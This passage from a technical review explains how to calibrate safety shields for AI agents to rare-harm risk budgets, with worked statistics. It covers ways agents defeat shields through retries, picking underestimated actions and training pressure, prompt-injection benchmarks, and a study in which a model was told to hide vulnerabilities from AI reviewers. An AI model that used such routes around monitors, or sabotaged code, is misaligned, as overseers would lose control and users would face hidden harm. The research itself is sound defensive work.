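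These Brier scores are calculated against the sampled share of unsafe answers, so a perfect predictor would score zero. They can't be compared with the agents' Brier scores for success, which used outcomes of 0 or 1. ProbGuard was trained to predict this share and most of the competing methods were not, which accounts for part of its improvement over them.

The targets contain both sampling error and the judge's mistakes. On one set of prompts, targets based on 16 answers typically differed from those based on 128 by about seven percentage points. More answers would reduce the sampling error, but not the judge's mistakes. The judge caught 94.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. If 1% of answers were unsafe, the judge would flag about 6.7% on average. A guardrail that learned this target perfectly would have an ECE near zero in the researchers' test, but its risk estimate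 would still be almost seven times the true risk.

### What the same method would need for actions

A developer could save the computer's state, let the agent take the proposed action and continue to the end of the task, then restore the saved state and repeat the process many times. The share of runs that ended in harm would be the training target. Unlike the single-action targets in Zhao and colleagues' tests, it would cover the rest of the episode.

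This requires an environment that the developer can reset. The sandbox in Zhao and colleagues' experiment could already restore a state and try one action from it. But nobody can take back a real email or payment, so the developer would have to simulate external services. Xiong and colleagues did this for JANUS by having a language model write the tools' responses. A target from such runs would reflect how often harm occurs in the simulation, which may differ from how often it occurs in reality.

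Repeated runs also use many tokens. A ProbGuard target needs 16 answers of at most 512 tokens each, or at most about 8,000 in total. The digital workflows used about 135,000 tokens per task without forecasts. If the average continuation is half as long as a full task, running 16 continuations for one proposed action would use about a million tokens.

Repetition doesn't capture every kind of uncertainty. When a language model finishes a sentence 16 times, the differences come from its own random choices, but the outcome of an agent deleting a folder may depend mostly on facts that stay the same in every repetition. In the Claude Code incident, restoring the machine and rerunning the command would probably have destroyed live files every time, while on an ordinary machine the command would never do so. The correct targets would be 100% for the first machine and 0% for the second. A predictor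 given only the command's text can learn the average, but only if such links are about as common on the training machines as on users' machines.

The developer also needs reliable labels for harm. A program can compare the files before and after a run and list the missing ones, which is probably more reliable than a language model's opinion of a text. The program can't determine whether the user wanted those files, so the user, or someone who knows what the user meant, has to supply that part of the label.

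Finally, the share of harmful runs after an action doesn't show how much the action contributed. If eight of 16 runs end in harm after the agent's proposed action, and eight of 16 also end in harm after the shield's safer replacement, blocking the proposal doesn't reduce the risk of harm. To make this comparison, the developer would need a second set of runs from the same saved state, using the replacement action.

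## Can rare harms be certified from the data available?

Reliable labels are useful only if there are enough of them, and rare harms produce very few. Anthropic had only 52 real overreaching actions to test auto mode on. Each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice and label it. With so few cases, the measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

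Certifying a risk budget means showing from data, with a stated guarantee, that harm stays within it. Certifying a small budget takes far more than 52 cases.

### How many cases a budget needs

The threshold formula of conformal risk control counts the next action as harmful, so with *n* calibration cases its estimate of the risk can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), even if none of the cases was harmful. A 1% budget therefore needs at least 99 cases. A 0.1% budget needs at least 999, and with fewer, no threshold meets it and the shield has to block every action. Even with exactly 999, the threshold must lie below the score of every harmful case, so one harmful action with a very low score, or one wrong label, can force the shield to block almost everything.

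A second limit applies to tests of an agent, with or without a shield. If the agent causes harm in a share *p* of independent trials, the chance of *n* harmless trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this rule to ordinary software, where showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure. For an agent, a limit of 0.02% per step keeps the risk of harm over a 50-step run at about 1%. Showing that the agent meets that limit takes about 15,000 steps without harm.

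| Risk budget | Fewest calibration cases for conformal risk control | Harmless trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | 4,999 | 14,978 |

The values in the last column are about three times those in the middle one because conformal risk control guarantees a limit on risk only on average over calibration sets. A developer with one set of 999 harmless cases can't rule out a true harm rate of 0.3% with 95% confidence.

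The last column also assumes that no trial ends in harm. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies programs trained by reinforcement learning, requires 45 episodes to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence if there are no failures, 77 if there is one, 105 if there are two and 306 if there are ten. For the 0.02% limit, a single harm raises the requirement from about 15,000 steps to about 23,700.

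Steps within a run are usually not independent, and 50 steps that share one misunderstanding are closer to one trial than to 50. Counting whole runs avoids this problem and requires almost no extra data, since 299 harmless runs of 50 steps contain 14,950 steps.

Repeating a test may add little evidence if the runs are not independent. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its agents with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, but these were 72 scenarios run ten times each. The upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but 4% if the outcome depended only on the scenario.

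### What a better predictor would have to assume

Neither limit depends on the quality of the risk score. The term 1/(*n* + 1) contains no scores, so even a predictor that ranked every harmful action above every harmless one would need 999 cases for a 0.1% budget. Better ranking lets the shield allow more harmless actions within the budget, but it doesn't make a smaller budget possible. Similarly, an agent with a 0.3% risk per action will complete 999 actions without harm about 5% of the time, whatever risks a predictor estimated for them.

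A developer who relied on a predictor instead of the tests would still need to check the predictor's estimates. An estimate of 0.02% risk is a claim about how often actions with that estimate cause harm, and checking it would take about 15,000 such actions, all of them harmless.

To work with less data, a predictor has to generalise from common harms to rare ones. It might learn from thousands of overwritten files and a handful of destroyed databases. Using the file data to set probabilities for destroyed databases assumes that a given score corresponds to the same frequency of harm in both, and more data on overwritten files can't test that assumption. The Bayesian approach of Bengio and his co-authors makes a corresponding assumption, that the true theory is among the candidates and has a high enough prior.

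An explicit assumption about how a harm occurs can greatly tighten the bound on its probability. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) considers harms that require an agent to pass several milestones in order. It reanalyses an earlier evaluation in which two Gemini 1.0 models each made ten attempts at each of four milestones, starting from prepared states, and failed every time. Forty failures at a single-step action would put its probability below 8.8% with 97.5% confidence. If the probabilities of the four milestones multiply, each model's forty failures put its chance of passing all four in a row below about 0.006% with the same confidence.

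Multiplying across milestones is valid only if the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. A single hidden cause, such as a leaked password that works at every stage, would break this condition, and the tests can't detect it. The number of attempts the test record can cover also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If the risk of completing the whole task must stay below 1%, the record covers 169 attempts when each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten when the agent keeps its progress. Multiplying doesn't help with accidents that take only one step, such as a recursive delete.

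Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume a particular shape for the tail of the risk distribution. They estimate the probability that the model's answer will show some unwanted behaviour for each query in a small sample. They then fit a line to the ten highest values, on a suitable scale, and extend it to predict the highest value in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to show a developer which behaviours to fix before release, but not to set a risk budget, because a forecast of 0.1% could mean a true risk of 1%. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did.

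### Harm per step and harm per episode

How much data a developer has and what the guarantee means both depend on what counts as one case. The phone shield of Feng and colleagues has a budget for each step. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where judging single steps fails. An agent reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note, and later emails the note to somebody outside the organisation. The email is a leak only because of what the agent read earlier.

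They also prove that the rate of harmful steps can be small even when the risk per episode is large. Suppose every episode has 50 steps, and 30% of episodes cause harm, only at the last step. At most 1 step in 50 is harmful in any episode, so no episode exceeds a 2% budget for harmful steps, yet 30% of them end in harm. Padding the episodes with harmless steps would lower the rate further without preventing any harm.

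Their method, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), assigns one loss to each run. A ledger defines which events count as harm, such as private data reaching an outsider or a payment that an attacker requested. The loss is 0 until the first such event and 1 from then on, even if the agent later repairs the damage. A gate stops the run before the first action whose score exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers replay recorded runs, cut each one off where the gate would have stopped it, and check whether the ledger already contains a harmful event. A higher threshold never stops a run earlier, so the loss never falls as the threshold rises, as conformal risk control requires. Only whole runs have to be exchangeable, so the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way.

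G-CARB changes the evidence the scorer receives. It links earlier records to the proposed action when they share an identifier or a distinctive piece of text. If a path of these links leads from private data to the action, the scorer receives only the records on such paths.

Yu and colleagues tested both ideas on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool responses may contain an attacker's instructions. They used 984 recorded runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. Without a gate, 13.3% of the Qwen2.5 runs and 22.5% of the Qwen3 runs caused harm. They also calibrated another gate on the harmful-step rate. With a 5% budget, it kept Qwen2.5's harmful-step rate at 2.7%, but 13.3% of the runs still caused harm, the same share as without a gate. With a 10% budget, Qwen3's harmful-step rate was 4.4%, and again the gate prevented no measurable harm. The comparison is imperfect because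 this gate scored each proposed action without any history.

With the ledger and a 5% budget per run, G-CARB reduced the share of harmful runs to 3.5% for Qwen2.5 and 4.1% for Qwen3. It did so by stopping about half of the Qwen2.5 runs and 99% of the Qwen3 runs.

Choosing records by their links made no visible difference on this benchmark. When the researchers gave the scorer the same number of randomly chosen records, the harm rates at the 5% budget were the same and the gate stopped nearly the same number of runs. With these random records, Qwen2.5 completed 16.8% of its tasks, compared with 43.6% without a gate. The scorer adds points for any private or suspicious record in its input, even one unrelated to the proposed action, so shortening the input lowers the score and avoids some needless stops. The links did matter in one set of runs the researchers constructed for the purpose, where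 G-CARB stopped none of the harmless runs and random selection stopped two-thirds of them.

The drawback of a budget per run is that even a long log counts as only one case. Yu and colleagues calibrated on 492 runs, which can't support a budget below 0.2%. Even all 984 runs couldn't quite support a budget of 0.1%. The guarantee also covers only events recorded in the ledger. Nobody has independently audited the ledger, and it may not record a leak that the agent paraphrases.

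### Harm in a single field

An average over the parts of a tool call can hide harm in much the same way. Rahman and colleagues divide the fields of a call by role. Target fields specify a recipient or a payment account, and made up about 12% of all fields in their data. If every violation falls in a group that makes up a share *s* of the fields, then

violation rate in the group = overall rate / *s*

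so a 1% budget for all fields permits violations in about 8% of the target fields. The tests showed this kind of concentration. With GPT-4o as the agent and an overall budget of 10%, attackers changed 10.5% of the target fields. On InjecAgent, a second benchmark, the overall rate with GPT-4o-mini was only 2.9% under the same budget, but the shield had let through every attacked target field.

Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each role, so each role needs enough calibration cases of its own. Target fields had 145 to 531 cases per model, enough for a 1% budget but not for 0.1%. Credential fields, such as passwords and access keys, had 0 to 22. The smallest budget these cases could support averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, for which some random splits contained no credentials. All six models together produced about 91 credential fields, but certifying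 a 1% limit with 95% confidence takes about 300.

For the target fields, separate thresholds worked well but reduced task completion. In one test with a 1% budget, the researchers observed no violations in any model's held-out target fields, though with so few fields the true rate could be as high as 2.1%. GPT-4o completed 35.7% of its tasks without a defence, 10.7% when the shield rejected every suspicious call, and 28.9% when the shield instead restored suspicious fields to a trusted value. Across the six models, average completion was 9.9% with rejection and 25.2% with restoration. These are estimates from recorded runs, in which the agent could not try something else after a block.

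### Pooling, provoked harms and outright bans

Rahman and colleagues address the shortage by pooling credentials with target and command fields. The pool is large enough for a 1% budget with every model, and they observed no credential violations. But the guarantee covers only the average violation rate across the pool. GPT-4o's pool contained about 500 fields, of which 8 to 22 were credentials. If all the violations were in credentials, a 1% budget for the pool would permit violations in roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the credentials.

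Developers can also provoke the harm in tests. Suppose 1% of the folders that agents delete contain links to live files. A developer creates 500 such folders on test machines, and the shield blocks every deletion. By the 3/*n* rule, the shield misses at most 0.6% of these deletions, so at most 0.006% of all deletions would get past it and destroy linked files. Getting the same bound from ordinary use would take about 50,000 harmless deletions.

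The saving depends on 1% of users' folders containing such links. If 10% do, the bound is ten times higher. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) states the condition formally. A tester may choose some tasks more often than users do, but must know the ratio between the two frequencies, and the ratio must have an upper limit.

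*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a case where the ratio is easier to obtain. The method alters a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for how much more likely the altered model was to give each one. This correction is possible because the probability of an answer can be calculated under both models. The method helps when harm depends on the model's random choices, but it can't estimate how many folders contain links.

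Provoked cases may also be easier to detect than real ones. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, about a third of its miss rate for the real actions. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, which may explain part of the gap. But in most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. Ambiguity about consent is hard to reproduce in a synthetic test.

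A developer can only provoke harms that somebody has thought of. Li and colleagues estimate how likely the next session is to contain a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. They applied their method to about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, most of them presumably ordinary mistakes. On average, they needed about 3,000 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind. They also point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected damage if an event too rare to appear in any sample can cause unlimited harm.

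For the worst actions, that is a strong argument for an outright ban, which doesn't require a probability estimate. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Rules can also reduce the amount of testing needed, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* explains for software. If a developer can prove that 99% of an agent's actions are harmless, for example because they only read files, the remaining 1% can have a harm rate of 2% without taking the total above 0.02%. Showing that the remaining group stays within that 2% takes 149 harmless trials from the group, instead of 15,000 from all actions. However, the proof must be correct and the developer must know how large the remaining group is. Banning an action blocks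 all its legitimate uses and doesn't prevent harms that nobody foresaw.

### Attack rates in benchmarks and in ordinary use

The harm rate in a benchmark depends on how its designers built it. In Rahman and colleagues' data, attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of the target fields. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that it is much less clear from controlled experiments how common such attacks are on real web pages.

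This matters for calibration because

violation rate = share of fields attacked × share of attacked fields that the attacker changes

If attackers target one field in 10,000, even a shield that stops no attacks meets a 1% budget. A threshold calibrated on benchmark data may instead block much harmless work to prevent attacks that few users face. Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on how common attacks are. The developer then needs enough attacks for calibration, and they must resemble those that users will encounter.

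Misbehaviour without an attacker is also much rarer in ordinary use than harm is in these benchmarks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast its frequency for OpenAI's models. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of one behaviour per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. The largest errors occurred mainly because the test environment differed from the real one, for instance in how tools worked. Even a typical error matters for a small risk budget, because if a forecast of 0.02% is too low by a factor of five, the true rate is 0.1%.

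## Does the guarantee survive intervention, drift and attack?

A threshold that keeps harm within the budget on recorded runs can fail once the shield is in use, partly because the shield changes the runs. A blocked agent tries something else, and nobody learns what the blocked action would have done. An agent with several options may pick the one whose risk the predictor underestimates most. Tools, users and attackers also change over time.

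### When a block changes the run

Yu and colleagues prove in their work on G-CARB that a replay of recorded runs matches live use when the shield has the same information in both settings and does not affect the agent or its environment before rejecting an action. After a rejection, G-CARB ends the run and hands over to a person or a sandbox. The recording is accurate up to that point, and it doesn't matter what the agent would have done next.

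Many other shields let the agent continue. SafePred sends back an explanation and requests another action, and the household monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The agent may then take actions that don't appear in any recorded run, so to evaluate such a shield, a developer has to collect new runs with the warnings or retries in place.

Retries can greatly increase the chance that a harmful command gets past a shield. Suppose a shield catches 90% of harmful commands, and the agent rewrites each blocked command and tries again. If each version has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five versions gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A replay that stops at the first block would leave out the retries and give an estimate of 10%.

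Collecting new runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because a threshold chosen from those runs may change the agent's behaviour again. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, deal with this by starting from the safest threshold and loosening it in small steps, with new labelled cases at each step. They move to a new threshold only if

harm rate it would have had on the latest cases + margin for sampling error + *g* × size of the step ≤ budget

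Here *g* is an upper limit on how fast the losses can change as the threshold moves. If *g* is large enough, with a probability chosen in advance, every threshold used stays within the budget.

They tested the method on simulated credit applications, where applicants could lower their apparent risk by 0.3 if that was enough to get approved. The limit allowed at most 30% of applicants to be approved automatically and later fall seriously behind on payments. With 2,000 cases per round and a large enough *g*, the method stayed within the limit. By the same formulas, a 1% limit would need at least 4,300 labelled cases per round, assuming up to 100 rounds and 90% confidence overall.

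A developer has to guess *g* from knowledge of the domain, which is difficult when the agent is a language model. An agent that discovers a way around the shield may change its behaviour abruptly and keep changing it while the threshold stays the same.

### What blocked actions would have done

Li and colleagues' calculation also uses the outcomes of cases that the previous threshold rejected. A credit dataset contains those outcomes, but when a shield blocks a deletion, nobody finds out whether the files mattered.

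Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the shield blocks 18 of the harmful actions and 82 harmless ones. The log of 900 executed actions contains two harms, a rate of 0.2%. A developer who mistook this for the agent's own harm rate, which is 2%, might decide the shield was unnecessary. Retraining the predictor on the executed actions would give it only two harmful examples, both of which it had already missed. If the developer also labelled the blocked actions as harmless, the predictor would learn to rate the most dangerous proposals as safe.

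The log can reveal underestimates, because harm eventually occurs and somebody may notice, but not overestimates, because the shield keeps blocking those actions.

Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on runs recorded without a gate, where the outcome of every action is known. That is reasonable in a test environment but not on a user's laptop. A developer could instead run a random tenth of the blocked actions on a disposable copy of the machine and count each result ten times. This would work for most file operations, but not for real emails or payments.

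### Choosing the action with the lowest estimate

Suppose an agent has five plans for cleaning up a project, each with a true risk of 4%. The predictor independently gives each plan either 2% or 6%, with equal probability, so its estimates are right on average. If the agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be 2% in 31 cases out of 32, even though the plan's true risk is still 4%.

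A predictor can be calibrated on single proposals and still fail when the agent can choose among several. Suppose there are 900 routine tasks, where the proposed action has a 0.5% risk, and 1,000 dangerous tasks, where it has a 5.5% risk. The predictor rates all the routine actions at 1%, mistakenly gives 100 of the dangerous actions the same rating, and rates the other 900 at 5.5%. About ten of the 1,000 actions rated at 1% (900 routine and 100 dangerous) cause harm, so the predictor is calibrated on single proposals.

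Suppose the agent can now propose up to ten versions of each action, stopping when one passes a 2% limit. If the predictor's mistakes are independent, about 65% of the dangerous tasks will produce a version rated at 1%.

| Versions per task | Actions allowed | Expected harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Up to 10 | 1,551 | 40 | 2.6% |

The harm rate is now above the limit, although the predictor hasn't changed. A conformal threshold calibrated on first proposals would have the same problem.

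Prinster and colleagues address a related problem, in which a developer estimates the risk of several new agents and deploys the most ambitious one that looks safe. Their method, conformal policy control, starts from an older agent whose risk is known to be acceptable. If the old agent takes action *a* with probability π₀(*a*) and the new one with probability π(*a*), the deployed agent takes it with a probability proportional to

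the smaller of π(*a*) and β · π₀(*a*)

Suppose the old agent proposes a recursive deletion in 1% of cases and the new one in 10%. With β = 2, the new agent's probability is capped at 2%, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 raises it to about 2.2%. The result matches the old agent when β is very small and the new agent when β is very large.

The method estimates risk from the old agent's record. It weights each recorded case by the deployed agent's probability of taking that action divided by the old agent's, so each recorded deletion counts about 2.2 times. As in the search over thresholds, the developer raises β from its safest value and stops before the weighted harm rate, with the usual correction, exceeds the budget. The proof accounts for this search, so the guarantee applies to the agent the developer ends up deploying, subject to the same stability condition as before.

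This also reduces the problem of missing outcomes, because the developer needs only the outcomes of the old agent's actions. But the old agent must have some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If it almost never deleted folders, the few cases where it did would get very large weights. The method also requires each action's probability, which users of a closed model often can't obtain, and it assumes that the situations agents face stay the same.

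In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated biomolecular design problem. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's constraints. With risk limits somewhat above 60%, the model slightly outperformed the unrestricted version because it wasted fewer trials. In another experiment, the method was used to choose training data for regression models and kept the violation rate at its 20% target. The restriction worked in both experiments, but at risk limits far too high for destructive commands.

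### When tools, users and attackers change

No method can certify the same level of risk after conditions change unless it assumes some connection between the old cases and the new ones, as Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, point out. They assume that similar runs have similar risks. Their method combines the risk scores *s* of a run's steps into one score:

run score = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₜ)

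It then gives more weight to old runs that resemble the current ones. If the threshold leaves enough margin for sampling error, then with high probability

risk ≤ budget + *L* × distance between the old and new runs

where *L* is the fastest that risk can change with distance. The developer has to estimate both *L* and the distance, and also choose the features that define it. If none of those features records a new kind of tool failure, the distance may look small when the risk has risen sharply.

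The ToolChain-CRC paper tested its method on an agent that looked up passages, sometimes used a counting tool, and answered questions. Partway through, retrieval became less reliable, and there were more distracting passages and tool tasks. The target was to accept failed runs in no more than 8% of tasks. A rule calibrated only on final answers accepted them in 35.5% of tasks, because it missed errors in earlier steps. ToolChain-CRC reduced this to 5.5%, but it intervened in 86.4% of tasks. The paper defines the 5.5% as a share of all tasks, so about 40% of the runs ToolChain-CRC accepted had failed.

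The theorem doesn't explain even this result. On average, the weighted old runs carried about as much information as 321 equally weighted ones. With 100 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, that requires a sampling margin of about 11 percentage points, which is more than the 8% budget. In a separate simulation, the estimated margin for drift and sampling error was 67.5 points, and the method kept the risk at 0.3% by intervening in 97.7% of cases. Its drift estimate is therefore more useful as a warning to collect new data than as part of a guarantee.

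Rahman and colleagues claim a certificate only when new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, or after recalibration. When they kept the old thresholds under eight changed conditions, their method stayed within its budget every time, while two methods modelled on existing defences did so 61% and 48% of the time. In the hardest setting, the attacker chose the least detectable successful prompt from several candidates, which again selects for underestimated risks. This is good evidence about the conditions they tested, but future attacks may differ from all of them.

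Training an agent with the shield in place could have a similar effect over many more attempts. If the agent earns more reward when its actions pass, training favours actions that pass, including harmful ones whose risk the shield underestimates, whether or not the agent intends this. Bengio and colleagues' rule against rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its answers would not prevent this, because it applies only to the predictor's training. A developer can keep the shield's scores out of the agent's reward, test the agent with a separate predictor, and recalibrate for each new version. None of these measures guarantees that the agent has not found a blind spot.

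### Evidence that an attacker can write

A risk predictor may have to read web pages, files and tool outputs, some of them written by an attacker. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested how models respond to uninformative evidence that looks authoritative. Twelve models were asked questions such as whether bitcoin's price would be higher in 30 days. They could make a forecast, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. On 40 questions of this kind, they made a forecast 6.5% of the time when given only the question and 54.0% when also given a full panel of market indicators.

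In a further experiment across 24 market events, the models made a forecast 24.5% of the time without the full panel, 37.6% with a genuine panel and 36.8% with a panel whose figures were all invented. Most of the increase came from three Claude models, whose rate rose from 1.4% to 40.3% with either panel. Four other models never made a forecast, and three nearly always did.

The stated probabilities changed much less than the decisions. On the 40 questions, their average distance from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points. They were also uninformative at best, with an AUROC of 0.346 among the forecasts that models made with the full panel, which means a higher probability usually went to the wrong outcome. This may partly reflect the period tested, because the models tended to follow recent price trends.

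The study did not measure whether invented evidence can lower an estimate of harm, but it gives reason to test for this. An attacker could, for example, add a professional-looking report falsely stating that a folder contains no links to other files. A developer could check how the shield responds to such a report, and should examine the verdicts as well as the probabilities, since the verdicts may change much more. The shield would be safer still if it looked for links itself and treated the report only as a claim.

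Asking the models to decide first whether the question could be answered reduced the rate of forecasts from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. A shield could similarly check whether the available evidence is enough to determine an action's risk, and refer the action to the user if it isn't. Enforcing that step from outside the model is probably better. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models can predict their own weaknesses, found that even models with above-chance self-knowledge failed to act on it in 56.2% of cases in their weak domains.

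### Adjusting the threshold after every outcome

Instead of assuming that new cases resemble old ones, a shield can correct itself as it goes. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give a simple rule for this. Applied to a shield's threshold, it is

new threshold = old threshold + η × (budget − loss)

where the loss is 1 after a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a 1% budget and η = 0.1, each harmless action raises the threshold by 0.001 and each harm lowers it by 0.099. One harm therefore cancels out 99 harmless actions, and if harm is more frequent than 1 in 100, the threshold falls.

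The method requires a threshold low enough to bring losses within the budget after at most *K* steps. If the starting threshold is a distance *D* above that level, then after *t* steps

average loss ≤ budget + (*D*/η + *K*)/*t*

The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, including one chosen by an attacker. The rule doesn't need outcomes for blocked actions, since an action that never ran counts as a loss of 0.

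Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied the rule to a coding agent that might be sabotaging its work. For each of 300 software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. In about half the tasks, the researchers told it to hide a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten reviewers, all instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch, and the system chose the one with the highest value of

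usefulness − λ × concern

Concern is the total difference between the reviewers' scores for a patch and their scores for the minimal patch, which was always safe. The system raised λ after deploying a vulnerable patch and lowered it otherwise.

| Rule | Vulnerable patches deployed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
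| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Always use the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system followed its targets closely, and stayed within about two percentage points of the target even when the share of sabotaged tasks jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. That is better evidence of robustness to changed conditions than most methods have. But with a 5% target, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more tasks than always using the minimal patch, and it still let through 15 vulnerable patches.

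The system also learned immediately whether each deployed patch was vulnerable, because the researchers knew where they had asked for vulnerabilities. A company might not find a vulnerability for months. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to *d* tasks adds *d*/*t* to the bound after *t* tasks. With a delay of 100 tasks, the bound after 300 tasks would be 33 percentage points higher.

### Averages and irreversible harm

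The adjustment rule lowers the threshold only after harm occurs. With a 1% budget and η = 0.1, a run of 1,000 harmless actions raises the threshold by 1, which is the whole range of a score between 0 and 1. A shield that began by blocking nearly everything would then allow everything. That is acceptable if the harm is a failed build that somebody can repair, but not if it is the loss of the only copy of a database, which a stricter threshold afterwards cannot undo.

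The bound also allows many early harms. If the threshold starts 0.5 above a safe level that takes effect in one step, the limit is 7% after 100 actions, or seven harms, and 1.06% after 10,000 actions, or 106 harms. The theorem doesn't restrict when the harms happen. It also caps each loss at 1, so a harm 1,000 times worse than another may count the same.

One of Lekeufack and colleagues' own tests shows that meeting an average safety target does not rule out a collision. A simulated robot had to cross a busy area while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With the slowest of four adjustment rates, it averaged 3.3 metres but still collided with somebody. At the three faster rates it had no collisions, but its closest approach was between 1.1 and 1.3 metres.

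Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions. Their method, like Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, relies on a harmless fallback, which an agent halfway through moving a database may not have.
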